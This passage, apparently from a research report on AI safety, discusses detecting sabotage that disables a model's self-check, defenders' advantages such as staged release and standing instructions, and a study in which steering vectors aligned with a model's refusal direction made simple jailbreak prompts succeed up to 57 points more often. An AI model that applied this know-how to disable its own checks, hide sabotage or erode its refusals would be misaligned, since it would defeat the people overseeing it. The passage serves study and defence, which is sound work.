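Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such sabotage. Suppose a model's self-check raises its accuracy from 70% to 77%, as the selective check did in the earlier example, and a saboteur disables it. On a test of 100 questions, the 7-point loss is about 1.7 times the typical sampling error, so a buyer could easily attribute it to chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, it is more than 5 times the sampling error. The buyer can detect the sabotage with fewer questions by planting errors in the model's replies. Out of 100 planted errors, an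 intact check would correct about 30, while a disabled check would correct none.

### Acting first

It takes defenders very little effort to make a model more likely to check itself. For example, the instruction described earlier nearly quadrupled Llama's recoveries. A company that hosts a model can add an instruction like this to every conversation. Someone with access only to the conversation can't delete it, though they can still argue against it.

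Developers also have the weights before anyone else, so they can look for weak points and repair them before release. Releasing a model in stages gives them more time. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, then the model became more widely available online, and finally its weights were published.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar point about hacking in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Open models trail the best closed ones, so defenders with access to the closed models have time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated the gap in general capabilities at less than a year.

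Developers of open models don't seem to make full use of this advantage. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

### When steering has side effects

McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering, so making it more resistant could also block changes meant to make it safer.

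Steering can weaken a model's safety even when it has no harmful purpose. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness and sycophancy, then tried to get past the models' refusals with simple prompts. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of these attempts by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

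A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect on safety. Openness generally made the models easier to misuse, while a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems made them harder to misuse. How closely the steering vector lined up with the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. It accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

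When the researchers removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, steering affected safety less. This is stronger evidence that the overlap causes the problem. A developer steering a model towards more self-doubt could make the same correction, then test both the model's refusals and its ability to catch errors.
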